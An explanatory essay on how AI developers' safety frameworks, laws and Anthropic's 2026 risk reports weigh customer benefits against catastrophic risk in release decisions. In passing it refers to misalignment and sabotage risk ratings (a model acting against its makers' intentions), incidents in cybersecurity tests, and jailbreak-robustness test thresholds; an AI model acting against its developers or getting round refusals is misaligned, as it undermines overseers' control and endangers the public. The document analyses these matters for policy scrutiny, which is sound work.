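# How much customers' benefits should count when an AI developer justifies a risky release

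## What are downstream benefits, and why do they enter a release decision?

A downstream benefit of an AI model is a gain that reaches the developer's customers, their users or other people through use of the model. If a hospital uses a model to finish its paperwork sooner, both the hospital and the patients who wait less benefit. The developer, which trains the model and decides whether to release it, earns money from the same use, but that income is not a downstream benefit. Developers have begun to cite downstream benefits when they explain why they released a model that carries some risk of severe harm. Regulators of medicines and pesticides have long had to decide how much such gains should count, while AI developers mostly still decide this for themselves.

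### One release, four parties

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model. Hospitals could use it to catch missed diagnoses, software firms to find security flaws in their products, and university laboratories to design proteins. During testing, the developer's staff find that the model would make it slightly easier for a malicious person to produce a dangerous pathogen. Filters block most such requests, but not all. The developer has to decide whether to sell access.

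| Party | What it may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, market position, influence over the industry | Lawsuits, reputation, at worst the company |
| Downstream customer (the hospital, software firm or laboratory that uses the model or builds a product on it) | Saved time, lower costs, a better product | Money and staff time if the model works badly; liability for its errors |
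| The customer's users (patients, people who run the software) | Quicker care, safer software | Harm from the model's mistakes, often without knowing which model the customer chose |
| Bystanders (people who neither use the model nor agreed to the risk) | Perhaps a new medicine, years later | Health or life, if someone misuses the model |

The same person can appear in more than one row. For example, a patient whose care improves could still catch the disease in an outbreak. A company cannot lose more than it owns, but an epidemic can cost many times that, so the developer would bear only part of the loss in the worst case.

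Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a similar choice in April 2026, though the risk was hacking rather than pathogens. It published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible. The company instead gave access to selected technology partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful actors had comparable tools. Developers can often choose a limited release like this one, which provides part of the benefit at part of the risk.

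In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, lists several real gains like those in the invented case. The World Health Organization's Africa office now takes under an hour to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak, which used to take up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

### The terms of a release decision

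A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Under the July 2026 version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In a risk report, a developer assesses the overall risk of its models and explains why it went ahead with them. A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Parts of a risk report can come close to that form. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

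The terms for risk differ in what is subtracted. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of someone using the model above in a mass-casualty attack is 50 in 100,000 a year without filters and 10 in 100,000 with them. The second figure is the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are in place. It is also an absolute risk, because it includes risk that rivals' systems would create anyway. Now suppose that most would-be attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, so the release raises the total chance of an attack by only 2 in 100,000. That increase is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it.

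Even a small chance of catastrophe can mean large expected damage. Anthropic estimates in the August report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the chance were a hundredth of that, or 1 in 10,000, the expected damage would still be billions of dollars a year.

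Residual risk also includes the chance that a safeguard is not running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes a case from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers, the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons, did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had that access and generated some 133 million exchanges. An estimate of residual risk that assumed the filters were working everywhere would have been too low for those eleven months.

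A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would have happened without it, the counterfactual baseline. The choice of baseline changes the result. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) measures "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, so its baseline is a world in which the attacker has no AI. The marginal risk in the example is smaller because its baseline includes rival models. Gains need a baseline too. The net additional benefit is the part of a customer's gain, after costs, that would not have occurred without the release. A developer that counts only the risk its release adds beyond rivals' models has to count its customers' gains the same way, since a rival model that would help the attacker would probably help the hospital.

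A release decision can follow a threshold rule or a balancing rule. A threshold rule forbids release above a set level of risk, whatever the benefits. OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). A balancing rule permits more risk when the benefits are larger. One example is the risk-utility test in US product liability law, which compares a design's dangers with its usefulness and with safer alternatives.

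Anthropic has moved from the first kind of rule towards the second. According to the introduction to the April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company used to promise to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now promises to explain whether the risks "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

Under a strict threshold rule, the developer cannot count the hospitals' gains in its favor when it decides whether to release. Whoever set the threshold may already have taken those gains into account.

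### Revenue, customers' gains and strategic benefit

Saying that a release "has large benefits" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

The developer's revenue is the easiest benefit to measure and the least relevant to the public. Suppose the hospital pays $2 million a year for the model and saves staff time worth $5 million. The hospital gains $3 million, because the fee is a cost to it. Adding the developer's $2 million to the full $5 million counts the fee twice. Revenue also doesn't track the customer's gain very closely. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentions discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, and a clinic with such a discount may gain far more than it pays. Another customer may pay full price for a tool that saves it nothing, or use the tool mainly to take business from a competitor.

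Strategic benefit is the good that a developer expects to do by continuing to make some of the most capable models. Anthropic argues in the February report that a company at the frontier can work out safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and can advise policymakers with credibility it would otherwise lack. This argument doesn't depend on whether hospitals benefit. Even if they did very well, it could fail if each release mainly spurred rivals with weaker safeguards to move faster, a possibility that Anthropic raises in the same report.

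In practice the three overlap. Anthropic lists its work in health care, education and the life sciences among the things a frontier position makes possible, so customers' gains become part of the strategic argument. Its risk-benefit determination in February rested on keeping the company in that position. The sale of shares can also become part of the strategic argument. The Associated Press (2026), in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic presents its own stock market listing as a step towards mitigating the risks of AI. Counted this way, one hospital contract can appear three times, as income, as better care and as money for safety research.

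### Why count customers' gains, and why distrust the count

Delay also harms people. If the hospital model would prevent a hundred deaths a year, holding it back for six months would mean about fifty deaths that it could have prevented. Those fifty people can't be identified, but neither can the future victims of an attack, whom a risk assessment does count. Counting probable harm to strangers but not probable help to them would need some justification. A rule that ignored benefits would also treat a model that diagnoses cancer the same as one that writes advertising jingles, provided both carried the same risk. The harm from waiting is especially clear in computer security, where flaws that defenders have not yet found stay open to attackers. The hoped-for benefits also go well beyond present uses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls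 his earlier suggestion that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would postpone large benefits.

A developer that makes this argument profits when others accept it, and the sums are very large. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. A developer chooses which benefits to study, holds most of the usage data and decides how much weight they get. Its errors are unlikely to cancel out, because it has a strong reason to recheck an underestimate of the benefits, which costs it sales, and less reason to recheck an overestimate, which brings in money. A second problem would remain even if its staff were perfectly honest. Customers' gains tend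 to grow with sales, so a balancing rule gives the most credit to the product the company most wants to ship, and is least strict when commercial pressure is greatest.

When Mowshowitz read that Anthropic believed its continued development passed a cost-benefit test, he wrote, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this," but added that he could see both sides of the argument. The signatories of a statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published with *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) are harsher. They object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first".

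### What the amount of credit depends on

Both arguments can be right. How much credit a developer should get for its customers' gains then depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Would the gain have occurred anyway? The hospital might have bought a rival's model, or kept last year's and done nearly as well. On its page *Beneficial Deployments*, Anthropic argues that in global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility the full benefits are unlikely to emerge if left solely to the market. That is a reason to give more credit for gains in those fields. It also suggests less credit where several developers are competing for the same well-funded customer.

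2. How good is the evidence? The Ebola example shows that a report takes less time to write, which is worth having, but hours saved on a report are some distance from infections prevented. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care while only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the discrepancy. So far the gain is a better question, and whether more women will have safe births is still unknown.

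3. Who receives it? The hospital's $3 million could pay for shorter waiting lists or go to its shareholders. A total in dollars is the same in either case, and it also tends to favour customers who can pay over patients who cannot.

4. Who bears the risk? A patient who takes a drug accepts its side effects for the sake of its benefits. With the pathogen, the direct gains go to the customers and their users, while the danger extends to everyone an epidemic could reach, including people in countries where the developer sells nothing.

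5. Who does the weighing? Under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, make the final determination. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called risk reports valuable for transparency but observed that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Outside review has begun, on the company's terms. Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed one chapter of the August report: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the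 reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their subject was the risk of misalignment, and the company's account of its benefits was in another chapter.

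## What do developers' safety frameworks say about benefits?

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frontier safety frameworks, but only Anthropic now makes benefits part of its stated test for going ahead with a model. The other three promise to keep severe risk below some acceptable level (a threshold rule) and mention benefits mostly elsewhere. The difference is smaller in practice, because none of the companies states its acceptable level as a probability of harm, and each leaves senior staff to judge whether a model is below it. Those staff can let benefits to customers influence their judgement without recording that they did.

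The wording of these frameworks matters beyond these four companies. GovAI counted eleven developers that had followed Anthropic's example by March 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the same approach.

### Anthropic's old threshold

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Read literally, this commitment would have required the company to hold back a model that could cure cancer if it could not make that model safe enough.

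The commitment had an exception that depended on what rivals did, not on how much customers would benefit. GovAI recounts that Anthropic at first allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards catastrophe. From the 2024 version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

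Customers' benefits could still affect how a model is released. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe how it would vet partners who needed looser safeguards. It would consider their trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". A vaccine laboratory, for example, might get answers that filters would block for the general public.

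### The balancing rule in version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, begins with the aim of making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the perspective of the world at large. Each risk report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company will "explain whether, and if so why," it believes the identified risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic kept that wording in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

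This requires Anthropic to give reasons. Anthropic spends five pages on the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, but it does not define a benefit, specify whose benefits count or explain how to weigh them. It also does not specify what happens if the benefits do not justify the risks.

Anthropic also promises a separate "benefits analysis", but only if it has concluded that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the whole industry and it is defending its decision partly by appealing to marginal risk. It must then discuss the benefits of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier, including considerations related to its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These examples are all strategic benefits. The company may include other benefits, such as customers' gains, but it does not mention those.

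Under these two conditions, the defence that depends most on customers' gains would face the fewest extra requirements. If Anthropic judged the industry-wide risk to be high and defended a release purely by what hospitals would gain from it, without any comparison with rivals, it would not have to produce a separate benefits analysis, and the rule on board approval would not apply. This is probably unintended, since the extra steps were aimed at arguments about competitors.

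Some of version 3 still works as a threshold rule. Whatever rivals do, Anthropic undertakes to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones against chemical and biological misuse. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors, which Anthropic set out in full in version 3.1. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

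- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay if it has to.
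- If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Benefits play no part in these promises. The policy therefore combines some fixed safeguards, a threshold that applies again when rivals are far behind or careful, and a balancing rule for everything else. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

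### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so no single developer can solve the problem by acting well alone. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without any, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

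Whether the argument works depends on what a pause would lead to. If rivals took over the customers within weeks and nothing else changed, the pause would achieve little. But a leading developer that stopped selling its best model because it was too dangerous would attract a lot of attention. GovAI thinks such a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action on the collective problem. It thinks a risk report in which a developer finds the danger unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway will not provoke the same reaction.

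Even if the argument succeeds, it supports less than version 3 allows. It is a reason to consider rivals' conduct and the good Anthropic can do by staying at the frontier. But "corresponding benefits" is broad enough to include a hospital's savings, and the collective action problem doesn't explain why those should justify extra risk.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, had a rather negative first reaction. They worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency in return. They also pointed out that a company that believes in the collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

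They became more positive after closer study. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the old exception had made the commitment conditional from the start. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would do harm. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

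One argument against Anthropic's old rule was that it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new rule creates a similar problem by giving Anthropic a reason to find large benefits, since it must explain why they justify the risks. Anthropic has also set itself far fewer requirements for measuring benefits than for measuring dangerous capabilities.

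### Meta's threshold and its page on benefits

Meta (2025) sorted models into three tiers of risk: critical, high and moderate. It committed to considering "both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical tier. But it also ruled out releasing a high-risk model outside the company, and called for safeguards to bring the model's risk down to moderate. Benefits could therefore count in the release decision only when the risk was moderate, where there was the least risk to outweigh.

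Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier text in April 2026, omits the promise to weigh risks and benefits below the critical tier. At the planning stage, staff still record a model's "intended uses and anticipated benefits", but they do so to identify comparable models, whose behaviour helps them anticipate risks. The later decision to deploy starts from an assessment of residual risk. Meta applies a threshold rule to models in the high or critical tier, deploying them "only if" it has put in place and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model.

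However, the same document has a page near the end headed "Benefits Assessment", which Meta carried over almost unchanged from 2025. There, Meta says it believes in considering "both benefits and risks" when it decides how to develop and deploy advanced AI. In a note on the tiers, Meta adds that it may also consider factors outside the framework when making final deployment decisions.

These passages are consistent if Meta uses benefits to choose among the ways of staying below the threshold. There is some support for this reading, since Meta wants safeguards that deal with significant risks "without also eliminating the benefits". For a model that is very good at finding security flaws, for instance, it would study whether attackers or defenders gain more, and consider special access for defenders such as major software providers. It also sees potential benefits in giving trusted scientists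 access with fewer restrictions. Customers' gains would then affect who gets the model and with which filters, but not the threshold. However, Meta does not state that benefits can never justify going above the threshold, and a manager under pressure could read the page on benefits as allowing this.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". Its risk thresholds are indeed stricter. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now a model that could "substantially contribute" to one counts as high or critical. The prescribed responses have softened less than their new labels suggest. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", but Meta already planned in 2025 to add safeguards until the risk was moderate.

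Benefits can also influence a threshold rule when someone sets the threshold. In Meta's illustration for biological weapons, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting around refusals. A model could meet the 80% standard while answering one request in five unsafely. Not every such answer would help an attacker much, and a model that refused everything would be useless to medical researchers. Meta presumably chose 80% rather than 99% with usefulness or technical feasibility in mind, but it does not explain the figure.

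### OpenAI's threshold and who can accept the remaining risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions benefits in its introduction and in its descriptions of the capabilities that the company tracks. Biological capabilities, for example, may lead to "discoveries and cures" as well as weapons. The framework does not mention benefits when it covers the decision to deploy. A model with a "High" level of dangerous capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

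OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's list of what the group considers includes the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not benefits. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI doesn't specify which reasons for accepting those risks are or aren't allowed, so an executive could accept a risk because hospitals needed the model without breaking the framework. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, so the motive might become known.

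OpenAI's framework explicitly allows rivals' conduct to change its requirements. If another developer releases a system with High or "Critical" capability (the top level) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

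This clause is narrow compared with Anthropic's version 3, because OpenAI still has to keep the added risk small. But it could let safety standards slip gradually. If several developers adjusted in turn, each could truthfully report adding only a little risk to a baseline that the others had already raised. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this, but it only requires OpenAI to stay just above the standard of the least careful company.

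OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It accompanies the older document and covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Benefits appear in one sentence of the introduction. OpenAI again sets a threshold for deployment. If a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy it without adding measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. It also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

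OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. Its 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the others continue under closer monitoring.

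It is debatable whether this satisfied the instruction to halt. OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical, and it could regard the new controls as the missing standard. At the end of the announcement, OpenAI said it hoped such models would help defenders, but it did not give that benefit as a reason to continue. The framework may soon change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original version, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

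### Google DeepMind's two tests

Google DeepMind's framework is similar to OpenAI's. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate, meaning that it shows safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Customers' benefits are not part of this test. DeepMind adds that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so here too the stated reason for relaxing a safeguard is what rivals do.

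Google also has a balancing rule, but in a different document. Its *AI Principles*, revised in February 2025, commit it to developing and deploying models whose likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. If a model must also pass the safety case, the balancing rule can only make Google stricter. It could stop a release with acceptable risk and trivial benefits, but it could not allow one that failed the safety case. Under Anthropic's version 3, by contrast, benefits can justify a risk that the old threshold would have ruled out.

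### What the law requires

Lawmakers have asked developers to explain their safety decisions but have given them little guidance on benefits. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks (roughly, severe, large-scale risks) are acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, allows a safety margin, and tells the regulator why the risks meet the criteria and what would make that justification no longer hold.

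This is a threshold rule in which the developer proposes the threshold. No provision of the Code lets benefits make up for an unacceptable risk, though a company's hopes for its product could still influence the criteria it writes. Meta declined to sign the Code. Anthropic signed it and, as GovAI notes, keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations. In Europe, Anthropic therefore has to show that its risks are acceptable, whatever it argues about benefits in its risk reports.

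California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law sets no limit on risk and lets developers choose whether to weigh benefits. They must follow the rule they publish, whether it sets a risk threshold or balances risks against benefits. This gives every company a reason to promise less. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document it must follow in California, which gives its promise not to deploy above acceptable risk some legal force.

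New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the activity, so a developer might have been able to cite its customers' gains in its defence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

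### The texts compared

| Text | Kind of rule | Where benefits appear | Can benefits change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Threshold, with an exception for careless rivals | Plans for vetting partners | Only which safeguards a partner faces |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Mixture: balancing, plus some fixed safeguards and promises tied to rivals | Opening aim; every risk report; a separate analysis in some cases | Yes |
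| Meta, 2025 | Mixture: threshold, with balancing below it | Rule for models below the critical tier; page on benefits | Yes, but for release only at moderate risk |
| Meta, 2026 | Threshold | Planning stage; page on benefits | The form of release; probably not the threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Threshold, but leadership can accept residual risk | Introductions; descriptions of capabilities | Not a listed factor, but leadership has discretion |
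| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold | Google's separate *AI Principles* | They can count against a release, not rescue one |
| EU Code of Practice | Threshold that the developer proposes | Not in the test for acceptable risk | No provision for it |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and a duty to follow one's own framework | Nowhere in the duties on deployment | Only if the developer's framework allows it |
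| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Nowhere in the duties on deployment | Only if the developer's framework allows it |

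## What benefits has Anthropic claimed in its risk reports?

In both of its 2026 risk reports, from February and August, Anthropic concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it listed are strategic, such as developing safety methods that rivals can copy. Benefits to customers are a small part of the case, and the evidence for them is mostly user counts. Anthropic raised three of its four main risk ratings between the two reports but reached the same conclusion.

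GovAI found in March 2026 that no other developer offered a comparable case to examine, and there is little sign that this has changed. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's announcement about Astra that month covered only one model. Because Anthropic's rivals publish less, they avoid criticism that Anthropic receives.

### The benefits listed in February

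Anthropic devoted about four of the February report's more than 100 pages to the good it can do as a frontier company. It began with what it calls "especially beneficial deployments", meaning extra work on uses in fields such as the life sciences, education and health care. Its examples included discounts for nonprofits and a team that gives socially valuable users the kind of support its biggest customers get. It had also built tools for genomics research and connectors that link Claude to the scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used the connectors in the previous 28 days.

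Anthropic also claimed credit for making safety practices easy enough for others to adopt. It mentioned Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. It conceded that much of its technical safety research is aimed at scientific understanding and longer-term risks rather than immediate risk reduction.

Anthropic grouped the remaining benefits under informing the world about AI. It publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities and data on how people use AI at work. It has advised policymakers on export controls, and it supported California's SB 53, which became law. It thinks this work would do some good even if no rival copied its practices.

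Only the deployments are downstream benefits. The most concrete figure Anthropic gave for them is the count of scientists, which shows that people wanted the connectors but not how much they gained from them. Suppose each scientist saved one hour a month, worth $60. The total would be $7.2 million a year. If each saved ten hours a month, it would be $72 million. If a rival's tool would have served them just as well, the benefit would be close to zero. Similarly, the discounts show how much less a charity paid, but not what it achieved. Anthropic wrote that it believed its genomics tools were letting Claude make "significant contributions" to research, but it named no discovery.

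### From the benefits to the verdict

Anthropic's argument in February had four steps:

1. The risk in each of the four categories it assesses is low or very low.
2. A company at the frontier can do good that it could not do otherwise.
3. Continuing to develop and deploy models keeps Anthropic at the frontier.
4. Anthropic's development and deployment to date therefore pass the test.

The formal determination is two sentences long, and the second has no main clause, apparently because of an editing slip. The executive summary has a complete version.

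Outsiders, and later Anthropic itself, found problems with the low ratings in step 1. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked the human feedback platforms, where its filters were not running. The February verdict therefore depended on at least one rating that Anthropic no longer accepts.

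In step 2, Anthropic counted only its "differential impacts", meaning the good it does beyond what the industry as a whole does. This demanding standard excludes most of what ordinary paying customers gain. A bank whose programmers work faster with Claude, for example, could probably have bought a rival's model. But Anthropic did not test its own examples against the standard. It did not discuss whether the scientists would have found other tools, or whether SB 53 would have passed without its support.

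Anthropic assumed step 3 without arguing for it. If staying at the frontier is valuable, that supports the releases Anthropic needs to stay there, but the company did not try to identify them. Because a risk report covers the whole company, Anthropic judged all its activities together. A release that did more harm than good could therefore go unnoticed if the overall verdict was favourable.

Anthropic's frontier position also has a drawback, because building powerful models may help others build them sooner. Rivals can train on Claude's outputs against its terms of service or learn from Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's commercial success draws investment into the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation, but it may preserve the lead that democracies have over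 authoritarian governments. Anthropic treated this as a caveat to its low risk ratings. It applies at least as much to the benefits, since the frontier position that gives Anthropic influence over rivals also makes it likely to speed them up. Anyone who shares the Center for AI Safety's objection to the race for self-improving AI will count the frontier position mainly as a harm.

Even if every step of Anthropic's argument were correct, nobody outside the company could repeat its weighing of benefits against risks, because the company didn't put them in a common unit. It described the risks in words such as "very low" and the benefits in terms of users, publications and laws. It said it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, but it gave no such estimate for the benefits.

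This is excusable if the expected harm is small, because modest benefits are then enough to outweigh it and measuring them precisely would be wasted effort. Anthropic took roughly this view. It wrote that its section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose, and that it might then go into more detail. But evidence of benefit takes time to collect. To find out what a model does for hospitals, researchers need to compare hospitals that have it with similar ones that don't, which is much easier before everyone has access. A developer that waits until the risks are high may no longer be able to make the comparison.

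### Higher risk and the same verdict in August

The ratings rose within six months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the August ratings and verdict, which compare with February's as follows.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
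| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a misalignment rating of "very low", but it raised the rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company had Claude review that part of the report, and Claude wrote that senior staff had argued for and against the change.

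Benzinga reports that Anthropic acknowledged the balance between benefits and risks could shift as its systems became more capable. Anthropic's policy does not specify how far a risk rating would have to rise before that happened. Without a common unit for benefits and risks, a reader can't tell whether the benefits still outweigh the risks by a wide or narrow margin.

Anthropic's list of benefits changed more between February and August than its verdict did. Mowshowitz summarises the August list in eleven items, most of which concern how Anthropic behaves as a company. These include its support for state safety laws, its opposition to federal pre-emption of them, its work on Claude's character and welfare, its publication of risks, and its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Only two items are mainly about what people gain from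 using the models: Project Glasswing and the beneficial deployments, which headed the list in February and come last in Mowshowitz's summary.

Some of these items, including Anthropic's safeguards, may not belong among the benefits in a cost-benefit test. If filters reduce the chance of an attack with Claude's help, they already lower the residual risk, so listing them as a benefit counts them twice. They are a separate benefit only to the extent that other developers copy them.

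Anthropic lists other benefits whose matching harms are missing from its four ratings, which cover only certain kinds of catastrophic risk. It counts Project Glasswing in its favour but does not rate the risk of hacking, an omission that Mowshowitz finds odd. It also counts its work on labour market disruption as a benefit. The entry, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists public warnings, a research team, data on AI use and a guide to possible policies. This work may help governments respond to job losses, but the ratings do not cover the losses themselves. A test of costs and benefits to society would need to include the harms as well as the benefits.

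Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using an unreleased system, "Model 2", heavily for its own coding and data generation, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release it. The misalignment rating covers Model 2, so the public bears some risk from it. Because Model 2 has no customers, customer benefits cannot justify that risk, and any benefit to the public has to come indirectly, through Anthropic's research or later models. This lack of customer benefits will matter more if developers keep their strongest models to themselves.

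### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz responds to Anthropic's conclusion that its development passes the test with "They would think that." He had already criticized the rule itself on the grounds that the company cannot be objective. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if the outcome matters enough to it. Anthropic had promised to make a good argument but would itself decide what counted as one.

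He still finds some merit in several of the claims, which he calls "far more than nothing" but far short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic. He reads the list as an argument that good conduct should make up for advancing the frontier, and sums it up as "You should see the other guy." He thinks a lot depends on how Anthropic acts in future, because the point of reaching a strong position is to use it later.

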